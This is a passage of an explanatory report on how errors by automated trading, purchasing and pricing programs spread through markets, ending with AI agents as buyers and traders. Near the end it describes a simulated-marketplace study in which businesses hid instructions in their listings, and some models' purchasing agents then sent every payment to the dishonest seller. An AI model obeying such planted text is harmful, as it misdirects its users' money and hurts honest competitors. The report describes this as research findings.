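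The timing suggests the five-second pause ended the fall in futures. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said its controls had worked as designed. But buyers might have returned at those prices anyway, and the pause didn't restore the missing offers for individual shares. Trading halts can also add to confusion, as they did in August 2015.

### The dispute over the cause

The two regulators' staffs presented the selling program as the trigger in a market that was already fragile. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", although he too thought the sale had sent the market into shock.

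CME Group objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day, and less than 9% of those traded while the program was running. CME had a commercial interest in defending its market, and its percentages understate the sale because total volume counts the same contract every time it changes hands. Net sales are a better measure. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, the other sellers would have sold about 45,000, fewer than the buyers took. The comparison is rough, since some of those buyers probably came only because the price had dropped, but by this measure the program's part in the selling was far larger than 1.3%.

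The order's size alone does not explain the crash. The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts between 2:45 and 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were rising. Buyers had returned, so each sale moved the price less, and the feedback between falling prices and further sales had weakened.

Several early accounts blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this with records that identify the trader behind each futures transaction on 6 May and the three days before. The most active fast traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. They had always held small positions for short periods, which helps others trade on an ordinary day. But the most they usually held between them was only about a twentieth of what the program had to sell. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these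 traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. A fast trader selling a contract takes the last good offer to buy before a slower seller can reach it.

Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Traders can buy the same American share, or products that track the same index, in many markets, and arbitrage normally keeps the prices close together. A large seller in one market therefore draws indirectly on buyers in all of them. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), they argue that this arbitrage broke down and left the seller with only the buyers in its own market. They explained in INSEAD Knowledge that prices in different markets had drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares in which arbitrage failed first were also the first to crash.

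The regulators' preliminary figures fit this account. The index and the fund that tracks it were 0.1 percentage points apart at 2:40 and 1.5 points apart at their lows, though the two lows may not have come at the same moment. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". The growing danger of a crash could have made arbitrage too risky, in which case the breakdown in arbitrage was an early symptom of the crash.

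Their account seems to contradict the official one, in which arbitrage traders spread the fall by selling shares, but both can be right about different minutes of the crash. While arbitrage worked, it moved selling pressure from the futures market to shares, much as links between the networks in Brummitt's sandpile model carry load from one to the other. When arbitrage stopped, the futures market had to absorb the remaining sales alone.

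In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. They alleged that on 6 May 2010 his program kept offers to sell E-minis, worth about $200 million, just above the market price, and that these made up at least a fifth of all offers to sell. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

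The guilty plea established that Sarao had deceived other traders, but not that he had caused the crash. By the prosecutors' own timeline, he had withdrawn the false offers by about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and he had used similar tactics on many days when no crash followed. Researchers who later reconstructed the entire order book thought it highly unlikely that his orders were the cause. His offers may have discouraged some buyers earlier in the afternoon, but the selling program is much more likely to have been the trigger, though it did so much damage only because the market was short of buyers.

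### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker and market maker that took part in roughly a tenth of US share trading. The SEC traced its failure to a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight's technicians installed new code for handling small investors' orders, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. According to Feldman's summary of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, no other technician checked the work.

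The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using years earlier but never deleted. On 1 August, incoming customer orders reactivated it on the eighth server. Power Peg needed a running count of completed trades to stop once it had bought or sold as much as the customer wanted. Knight had moved that count to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders after filling the customers' orders.

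SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second, while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, and would need to buy them back. It lost money on both groups, more than $460 million in total, because its own orders had pushed up the prices of the stocks it was buying and pushed down the prices of those it was selling.

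Knight's staff could have caught the error earlier. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but nobody acted on them. Then, while looking for the fault, engineers spread the failure by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg there too.

Knight Capital's trading losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The $12 million fine was the SEC's first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013). But the main share indices hardly moved on the day of the error, and no other large firm failed.

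Knight's purchases and sales nearly balanced, which probably did most to protect the wider market. Across all 154 stocks, Knight bought only about $350 million more than it sold, so its orders raised some prices and lowered others without pushing the whole market up or down. In 75 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. But while traders use the price of S&P 500 futures to value the rest of the market, they do not use the prices of 75 scattered companies that way.

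It also helped that Knight sold most of the unwanted portfolio to Goldman Sachs in a single private deal, at a discount, instead of through forced sales on the exchanges. Within a week, a group of investors put in $400 million, which allowed Knight to pay what it owed. Its shareholders bore the loss, partly because the new investors took most of the company. Customers who stopped using Knight could send their orders to other brokers, which had enough capacity. If Knight had failed that week with its debts unpaid, the same error might have caused losses for its creditors.

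### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later a trader at Citigroup's London company meant to sell a group of shares worth $58 million. He typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order worth $444 billion.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The *Final Notice* (2024) from a second regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, puts that amount at $196 billion.

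The order had set off 711 alerts. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. One window listed them all but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling through the others. There was no hard block on the total value of an order, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had one. Human monitoring also failed. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team, covering for absent colleagues, didn't react to 284 warnings about individual orders above the size limit.

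The trader noticed the mistake himself and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what he had intended to sell but less than 1% of what the algorithm had received. The algorithm's slow schedule left time for somebody to intervene, but the 2010 program's instructions did not.

Share prices fell in several countries, most sharply in the Nordic ones. Stockholm's main index was down by about 8% at one point and closed around 2% lower. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, blamed a very large sale by one participant. The British regulators say only that Citigroup's sales "coincided" with the falls. The falls lasted a few minutes, according to the FCA statement quoted in Portfolio Adviser. The sales were probably the trigger, since prices recovered quickly and no news accounted for the drop. Many traders who might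 have bought were also away because it was a public holiday in London. It is unclear how much of the fall came from other traders' programs, so the case is better evidence of price impact than of a long chain of forced sales.

### US Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014

Prices can move in a similar way even when investigators find no faulty order. Between 9:33 and 9:45 on the morning of 15 October 2014, the prices of American government bonds, called Treasuries, jumped and then fell back, the reverse of a flash crash. Treasuries are among the most heavily traded securities in the world. Traders quote them by their yield, the annual return to a buyer, which falls when the price rises. In those 12 minutes the yield on ten-year Treasuries dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then returned almost to where it had been. Its range over the whole day was 0.37 points. The range had been wider on only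 three days since 1998, and each of those followed a major policy announcement.

Five American authorities, including the Treasury, the SEC and the CFTC, studied the trading records and jointly reported in July 2015 that they had found no single cause. Weak retail sales figures published at 8:30 helped to explain an earlier rise in prices but not the 12-minute rise and fall. Standing offers had thinned out before it began, while trading volume was unusually high. Banks that dealt in the bonds widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and high-frequency firms offered smaller amounts. The authorities also saw a good deal of "self-trading", in which one firm's programs trade with each other. As on 6 May, heavy volume gave a misleading picture of how much anyone could buy or sell.

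Trading continued throughout, and prices recovered without a halt or mass cancellations. If no firm failed first, there was strictly speaking no contagion. But the loss of liquidity looks much like the one in 2010, which suggests that a thin market can swing violently after a series of ordinary orders. An investigator who looks for a bad order behind a crash may therefore find one to blame even if no single order caused it.

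### Why some errors stayed local

Neither the amount of money involved nor the time taken to stop an error explains which errors spread. Knight's error ran the longest and left the firm with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, but it barely moved the market as a whole. The 2010 program had sold only about $1.9 billion of futures when prices reached their low, and Citigroup's algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares.

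Direction seems to matter more. Knight's purchases and sales roughly cancelled out, while the other two firms only sold. What they sold also matters. The 2010 program sold a contract that arbitrage ties to the shares of 500 companies, so the selling pressure spread across the whole market within minutes. Buyers were also scarce during both one-sided sales, because of fear about Greece in one case and probably because of a holiday in the other. A firm can control the direction and pace of its orders, but the number of buyers depends on everyone else, so the same order may be harmless at one time and dangerous at another.

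A disruption can spread widely without ruining firms. The 2010 crash reached thousands of securities but reversed before it could bankrupt any major firm, whereas Knight's error reached few securities and almost destroyed the company. In a flash crash, people who sell near the bottom lose money, while those who can wait usually recover most of their losses. But if prices in 2010 had stayed low until lenders demanded more margin, some temporary losses would have become permanent.

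These explanations are fitted to three faulty orders and one episode without any, so they are closer to hypotheses than to findings. With so few cases, the effects of direction, liquidity and the choice of asset can't be separated. For example, Citigroup's order was one-sided and came on a holiday, and nobody knows what effect it would have had on a normal Monday. Other flash crashes have occurred, including a collapse of the pound in October 2016 that the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, saw as one of a series in fast electronic markets. But few left such a detailed public record.

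The selection also makes markets look safer than they may be. A fall counts as a flash crash only if prices recover, so the definition leaves out any faulty order that set off a lasting decline. At the other extreme, errors that do little damage rarely become public. In May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares of one company simultaneously to transfer a client's holding. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million size limit. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected, split it in two and sent the first part with no limit on the price. They bought 2 million shares without the matching sale and pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority described the episode six years later, in its notice about the much larger error of 2022.

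## Automated purchasing and supply chains

Share prices recovered from the flash crashes within minutes because buyers came back. A mistaken order for goods can do more lasting damage, since a factory may have bought materials and made the goods before anyone notices the error. Purchasing programs can also produce large swings in orders even when none of them has made a mistake.

### How forecasts enlarge orders

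Swings in orders tend to grow as they pass up a supply chain from customer to producer. Executives at Procter & Gamble named this the bullwhip effect, as Chen, Drezner and colleagues explain in *The Bullwhip Effect*. Families bought the company's nappies at a fairly steady rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers varied a good deal, and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more.

Many replenishment programs follow an order-up-to rule. In each period, the program orders enough to bring the stock on hand and on order up to a target. The target covers expected sales during the lead time, L, the number of periods an order takes to arrive. Programs often forecast sales by averaging sales over the last p periods.

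Suppose a shop sells 100 chargers a week, L is 2 and p is 5. One week it sells 110. The program has to replace those 110, and the five-week average has also risen from 100 to 102, which raises the two-week target by 4, so it orders 114. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the program orders 96.

The wholesaler's program receives only the order for 114 chargers, not the sales figure of 110. If it follows the same rule, it orders about 120, and the next firm's program orders about 127. Five weeks later, that third firm orders about 24 fewer than usual, although customers bought only ten extra chargers in all.

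Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large this effect must be. They compared the variance of orders with the variance of demand, where variance measures how widely a quantity swings around its average. If demand in each period is independent of demand in the others, the variance of orders is at least

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

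times the variance of demand. The formula follows from the rule itself. Leaving aside safety stock, each order equals (1 + L/p) times the latest demand, minus L/p times the demand that has just dropped out of the average. Squaring the two multipliers and adding them gives the formula. With L = 2 and p = 5 the result is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32, or 2.12.

After three firms the minimum is 2.12 × 2.12 × 2.12, or about 9.5. The rule in the charger example gives 13.5, because a shop's orders aren't independent from week to week. Each jump in orders brings a dip five weeks later, and the wholesaler's program enlarges both.

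If all three firms can see what customers buy and base their forecasts on that, the figure falls to about 6.3, so the bullwhip effect is smaller but still present. The third firm's orders then vary as much as those of a single firm with a lead time of six weeks, the sum of the three firms' lead times.

Lead time has a large effect because the formula squares it. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) gives this as the main reason why the effect is far stronger in semiconductor supply chains, where factories can take 12 weeks or more to deliver, than in consumer goods. With L = 12 and p = 5, the minimum is 17.3 at a single firm. Some versions of the formula add one period for the wait between orders, so a two-week delivery time means L = 3 and, with p = 5, a minimum of 2.92. A longer average lowers the minimum, to only 1.22 with L = 2 and p = 20, but the program takes longer to respond to a real change in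 demand.

Orders swing more than sales because the program updates its forecast. A program that always refilled to the same target would order exactly 110 after selling 110. According to *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), an order-up-to rule always enlarges swings if it uses a moving average like the one above, but not always if it uses a forecast in which trends fade.

The formula assumes that the shop can return surplus stock free of charge, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this simplification made little difference. The growth is smaller when one busy week tends to follow another.

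Real companies show a weaker effect than the example. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* examined 4,689 public American companies between 1974 and 2008. In about two thirds of them, purchases from suppliers varied more than sales to customers. The average increase was 15.8% of the variability of demand and the median was 6.7%, compared with 112% in the example, where the ratio was 2.12. Part of the gap may come from the data, since company-wide quarterly totals hide weekly swings in single products. But about a third of the companies didn't enlarge swings at all, so the formula for one common rule doesn't describe every firm.

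A bullwhip becomes a cascade of failures when one firm borrows to meet demand that disappears and then can't pay its own suppliers. The three firms in the charger example may all stay financially sound if they can store the extra stock cheaply.

### Orders that grow during a shortage

Buyers can enlarge the swings further by ordering more than they need. Suppose a supplier has 600 units, three shops each need 300, and the supplier divides the stock in proportion to their orders. If all three order 300, each receives 200. If one orders 600 instead, it receives 300 and the other two receive 150 each. If all three order 600, each receives 200 again, but the supplier now sees orders for 1,800 units from shops that need 900.

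A simple program could do this without any intention to mislead. If it received only two thirds of its last order, it might divide its need of 300 by two thirds and order 450. If all three programs do the same, each receives only 44% of its order and orders 675 next time. Orders grow by half in every round while deliveries stay at 200. If the supplier builds a new factory to meet these orders, the shops will cancel most of them as soon as their shelves are full.

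Cisco, which makes network equipment, suffered a loss of this kind in 2001. Equipment had been scarce the year before, and many customers had placed duplicate orders. Cisco built up inventory and promised to buy large quantities of components. Then spending on the internet collapsed, the company's quarterly sales fell by about 30%, and it wrote off roughly $2.25 billion of inventory. The duplicate orders had made demand look stronger than it was while Cisco was deciding how much to build. They can't explain all of the loss, because many customers also stopped buying.

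### Prices that respond to other prices

Pricing programs can also set off a spiral when no one places an order. In April 2011 Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found two Amazon sellers asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a book about fruit fly development. One seller was setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other was setting its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if a customer ordered the book.

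Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27, in every round. The more expensive copy cost about $2.2 million on 8 April and $23.7 million on 18 April, which is what ten daily rounds would produce. Then one seller's price dropped to about $106, presumably because somebody had noticed, and the other seller's price followed it down to about $135.

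The prices kept rising because the two multipliers, multiplied together, came to more than 1. If the second seller had added only 0.1% to the first seller's price, both prices would have slowly fallen. The episode did no known harm, because nobody had to buy the book. The same loop would matter more for a part that other programs had instructions to buy at any price.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents shop for insurance or electricity on behalf of many households. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large share of the agents switch to it together. The seller raises its price in response to the rush, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its own price, and the cycle repeats.

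Purchasing agents can overload sellers by all switching at once. Suppose each of two sellers sets tomorrow's price at $95 plus $10 times its share of today's customers. If every agent buys from seller A today, A's price tomorrow will be $105 and B's will be $95. All the agents then move to B, the prices swap, and all the agents move back, so each seller is overwhelmed one day and idle the next. If only a tenth of each seller's customers reconsider each day, the sellers end up with roughly half of the customers each and prices within $1 of each other.

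Households that take months to compare prices create this kind of delay unintentionally. Agents that check prices every hour would remove it, unless contracts or switching fees stopped them from switching quickly. Reid and colleagues present the cycle as a possibility and don't report a case of it happening.

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2012) proved mathematically that automatic responses can amplify price swings in an electricity system that passes live wholesale prices on to consumers. Suppose the grid operator sets each price based on the most recent demand. If a 10% price rise leads consumers to use 4% less power, less has to be generated and the next price is 5% below normal. Consumers then use 2% more, which puts the following price 2.5% above normal, and the swings die out. If the same 10% rise led consumers to use 10% less, the next price would be 12.5% below normal and the one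 after that 15.6% above, and the swings would keep growing.

The outcome depends on the ratio between how strongly consumers respond to price and how strongly producers do. Roozbehani and his co-authors proved that prices become more volatile as this ratio rises, and that the system can eventually become unstable. They warned that batteries and automatic controls would raise the ratio by making it easier for consumers to respond. In the example with two sellers, consumers respond as strongly as possible, because a one-cent difference in price moves every customer.

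The result depends on how the operator sets prices. A better forecast of how consumers will react, or a rule that changes prices gradually, could keep the same consumers from destabilising the system. The proof shows that a direct link between wholesale prices and automatic demand can make a grid unstable, but not that any existing grid has become unstable this way.

### When suppliers fail

In the examples so far, every supplier could still deliver. When one can't, a purchasing program may be able to order from another, but that helps only if the second supplier has the parts it needs.

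Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) modelled this problem for complex products, which need several inputs. Suppose every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. A supply link works with probability x, and the supplier at the other end must be able to produce as well. If r is the share of firms that can produce, then

r = [1 − (1 − xr)²]².

The expression in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one of an input's two suppliers delivers it. It is squared because the firm needs both inputs.

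When 90% of links work, about 97% of firms can produce. That share falls to 86% when 85% of links work, and to 79% when 84.4% do. Just below 84.4%, production stops everywhere. If each firm needed only one input, 96% of firms could still produce with 84% of links working, and the share would shrink smoothly as more links failed. Buldyrev's paired networks collapse suddenly for a similar reason. Each node needs a connection in both networks at once.

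The drop to zero depends on the assumption that supply chains go on indefinitely, with every supplier depending on further suppliers. Real chains end at mines, farms and wells, so a real decline would be steep but less sudden. Elliott and his co-authors also studied how much firms would choose to spend on making their links reliable. A more reliable link protects a firm's customers and their customers too, but the firm considers only its own benefit. As a result, firms in moderately productive networks spend too little and leave the network close to the point of collapse.

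The earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011 damaged firms in one region, which allowed Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) to measure how such losses spread to firms elsewhere. Losses reached firms with suppliers or customers in the damaged region, and also firms with only indirect links to it. The researchers estimated that the disaster and its aftermath reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. This is strong evidence of contagion, because most of the firms they compared were outside the directly damaged area. But production did not collapse across the country as it does in the model.

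Neither the model nor the study covers automated purchasing. A purchasing program could reduce such losses by finding a new supplier within minutes. But if many programs pick the same supplier, they may overload it, much as customers of a failed cloud zone can overload the remaining zones.

### Language models in the beer game

Researchers have begun to test AI agents as purchasers in the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Players pay for storing stock and for unfilled orders. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take about two weeks. Human players usually order too much after a shortage and then have to store the surplus.

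In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to copies of the same language model. Customers first bought 4 units a week, then 8. The researchers ran the 25-week game 30 times under identical conditions and compared the total costs with those of more than 100 students who had played the same game at Georgia Tech.

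The best arrangement, which used a small model called Qwen-3 4B, cost up to 80% less than the student teams. But the same model could do well in one game and badly in the next:

| Model | Average cost | Costliest of 30 games | Typical spread around the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
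| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Some of the published figures conflict. The paper's text gives 45% as the highest spread among the untrained models, but its results show 52% for Llama. The paper also reports savings of 77% for untrained Qwen and 33% for GPT-5 mini compared with the students. If the 77% is right, the average costs above imply a saving of about 43% for GPT-5 mini. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the exact savings.

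Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences between games the "agent bullwhip". In Qwen's games, the retailer's orders hardly differed from one game to the next. The wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew over the weeks, because an unusual order changes the stock that later decisions depend on. They appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, so the models' own decisions must have caused them. With steady demand, the order-up-to rule described earlier would settle into steady orders.

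One possible remedy is to ask the model many times and use its most common answer. The researchers tried this with 10 answers and with 100, but neither number made orders noticeably steadier. They concluded that the model lacked a sound policy for managing stock, rather than merely making random errors.

Extra training helped when the model learned from all four players' results, as the last row of the table shows. When the researchers trained a separate model for each player on that player's own costs, the chain did worse than with no extra training. This matters for real supply chains because separate companies rarely share their cost data.

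Without any training, a spending limit reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama. For Qwen, the reported reduction was 3% in one experiment and 22% in another. In the second experiment, the limit was twice total customer demand, and it also reduced the cost of the worst game by 45%. Such a limit is easy to choose in a game where the researchers know the demand in advance, but harder for a real firm.

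Shared information had mixed effects. Telling every player what customers had bought that week reduced costs by 7% to 38% for all four models the researchers tested. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of the swings reduced costs by 69% for an older model, GPT-4o mini, but the newer models did worse with these additions than with the current week's figure alone. Data about stock levels often made the bullwhip effect worse.

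People seem to respond to shared stock data differently from AI agents. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment by Croson and Donohue (2006) in which sharing this data reduced the bullwhip effect among human players but didn't eliminate it. A company that replaces its buyers with AI agents can't assume that the data will help the agents too.

Other experiments are hard to compare with Long's because their designs differ. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) used random demand of 0 to 8 units over 24 periods and gave the agents different attitudes to risk. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) mixed agents that reason briefly with agents that reason at length. All four players in Long's experiment used the same model, so it can't show whether a mixture would be steadier.

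The game also leaves out much of what makes real supply chains dangerous. Each stage has only one firm, so nobody can switch suppliers, and no firm goes bankrupt. Large orders raise costs, but they can't start a chain of unpaid debts as they could in a real market.

### Simulated marketplaces

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which buyers can choose among sellers. Each customer and each business had its own AI agent. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The smaller version of the market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

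If a purchase lacked a required item or feature, the customer gained nothing from it. Otherwise, the gain was the value of the purchase minus its price. The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers when the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its customer's request. Agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves.

Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 made outcomes worse still, reducing customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was using its lowest reasoning setting, so the comparison may understate its ability. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they had found.

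The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and type of business. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, though for GPT-4.1 it was only 4.5 times in the market for contractors. Businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from offering a better price.

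This bias doesn't fit easily with the cycle that Reid and colleagues describe, in which agents compare prices and rush to the cheapest seller. Agents that accept the first offer would not notice a small price cut elsewhere, though they could still crowd around the fastest seller. Which pattern is more likely may depend on the model, and neither experiment nor theory has settled the question.

A deceptive message could also influence many agents at once. The researchers let some businesses hide instructions in their descriptions, such as a command to ignore competitors. Agents using GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the dishonest business, while those using Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost unaffected. If thousands of customers used agents built on a vulnerable model, one such message would affect them all. Honest competitors would lose sales, and the dishonest seller might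 receive more orders than it could fill.

The experiment didn't test whether any of this would lead to a cascade. Neither the agents nor the market adapted to earlier purchases, so a rush of customers could not set off further price changes and more rushes. Bansal and colleagues suggest studying repeated trading and sudden shocks in later work.

### Purchasing agents in real use

Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets some bank customers authorise an AI agent to complete purchases. They also give a hypothetical example of how an error might pass between companies. A firm allows its agent to spend $20,000 on computer hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent had checked its limit only once, before several days of negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. By the time the firm notices, the seller may have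 shipped the goods or hired its own subcontractors.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that if AI agents trade with one another in markets closely tied to the rest of the economy, a crash like that of May 2010 could spread beyond those markets and cause widespread financial harm. They base this on a comparison with high-speed share trading and don't test it.

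No large failure caused by AI purchasing agents appears to be on the public record. In the best-known real trial, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The loss did not spread beyond Anthropic, because a shop of that size had no large debts to suppliers and no other company depended on its orders.

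## Do AI agents make cascades more likely?

When Claude lost money in the office shop, only Anthropic paid for it. Losses could spread further if many AI agents come to trade the same assets in the same markets. This concern rests on four premises: AI agents are gaining authority to trade, they respond alike, their orders arrive faster than markets can absorb them, and existing controls miss the result. If all four hold, AI agents could turn a disturbance that markets now absorb into a crash. No regulator or exchange appears to have blamed AI agents for a real crash, so the evidence consists of surveys, tests of individual models and simulations.

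### Authority to trade

Small investors already let AI agents trade for them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the broker Robinhood had counted more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026. The count doesn't show how many of the accounts are active, how much money they hold or which models they use.

Among financial firms, the share that uses agents depends heavily on how much freedom the agents have. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of British firms in October 2026, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the main figures:

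| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures describe the 105 firms that completed the full survey, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. They also cover every kind of work, so an agent that acts within defined restrictions might be sorting customers' complaints.

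The best objection to this premise comes from Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, who is herself worried about AI agents. She said in June 2026 that investors largely used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of autonomous agents could rise rapidly, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, still considered the use of such agents limited in systemically important functions. So the premise holds best for small investors, whose accounts may be numerous but hold little money.

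A broader definition of AI gives a much higher figure. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that machine-learning trading algorithms account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. The estimate doesn't separate programs that choose what to trade from programs that only carry out orders chosen by someone else. It does suggest that most learned models in today's markets are not language models, which matters because the two kinds can behave very differently.

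### How many agents decide independently

When 400 agents decide independently, their mistakes largely cancel out. One sells because it has misread a report, another buys for an equally poor reason, and the price hardly moves. The mistakes cancel less well if the agents tend to make the same ones. The effective number of independent agents expresses this:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)c).

Here n is the number of agents, and c is the average correlation between two agents' decisions, from 0 when their decisions are unrelated to 1 when they always move together. The effective number is how many independent agents would produce an average decision that varies as much as the average of these n agents. The formula follows because averaging n independent decisions divides the variance of a single decision by n, and correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)c.

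With a correlation of 0.1, 400 agents count as about 10 independent ones. Suppose each agent is equally likely to buy or sell 300 shares. If they decide independently, the typical gap between total purchases and total sales is 6,000 shares. With a correlation of 0.1 it is about 38,000, and if all 400 decide alike it is 120,000. Adding more agents barely raises the number of independent agents they count as, which can't exceed 1/c, where c is the correlation, or 10 here.

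Some measured correlations between language models are far higher. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market, where people bet on future events, in which ten model-based forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. At that correlation, even a million forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones. Other studies they cite found that different models make correlated errors and that eight models' predictions of share prices move together. In a market simulated by Ross and others, models given the same misleading commentary mispriced the asset together, and more capable models acted more alike.

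Firms that buy AI from outside suppliers may also end up with the same systems. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems firms reported and 53% of those the firms considered highly material. But the summary doesn't show how many firms share a supplier.

Agents with similar forecasts won't necessarily place similar orders. Two agents with the same opinion of a company may own different amounts of its shares, work under different limits and check the price at different times. An average correlation can also understate the risk of a cascade, because agents that differ on an ordinary day may agree in an emergency.

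Wang and Saxena's tests show how this can happen. They gave 108 market descriptions to three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and asked each model to buy, sell or hold. Each model received every description three times. Each description included recent share prices for one of three large companies, whether the price had risen or fallen in the past five minutes, and a position of 300 shares that was either new or already down 3%. Half also included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

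Without the report, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought shares in new positions after a fall, in up to 67% of cases, but sometimes sold when it was already losing money. With the report, Luna sold in 77% of cases, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and nearly every sale covered the whole position. Measuring the correlation between the models' trades on quiet days would have missed most of this agreement.

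### Learning programs and language models

But copies of the same language model don't always agree. Anand and colleagues, of the European Central Bank (ECB), Germany's central bank and two universities, simulated investors in a mutual fund who must decide whether to take their money out. If the fund's investments are poor enough, it fails whatever the investors do, and if its investments are strong enough, it survives even if everyone leaves. Between these two levels, each investor should do what the others do, so economic theory allows either outcome.

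Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much reward each one brings. The others were language models that had the same goal but reasoned from a written description of the situation.

The Q-learning investors coordinated closely on the wrong action, all withdrawing even when the fund could have survived a complete withdrawal. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too.

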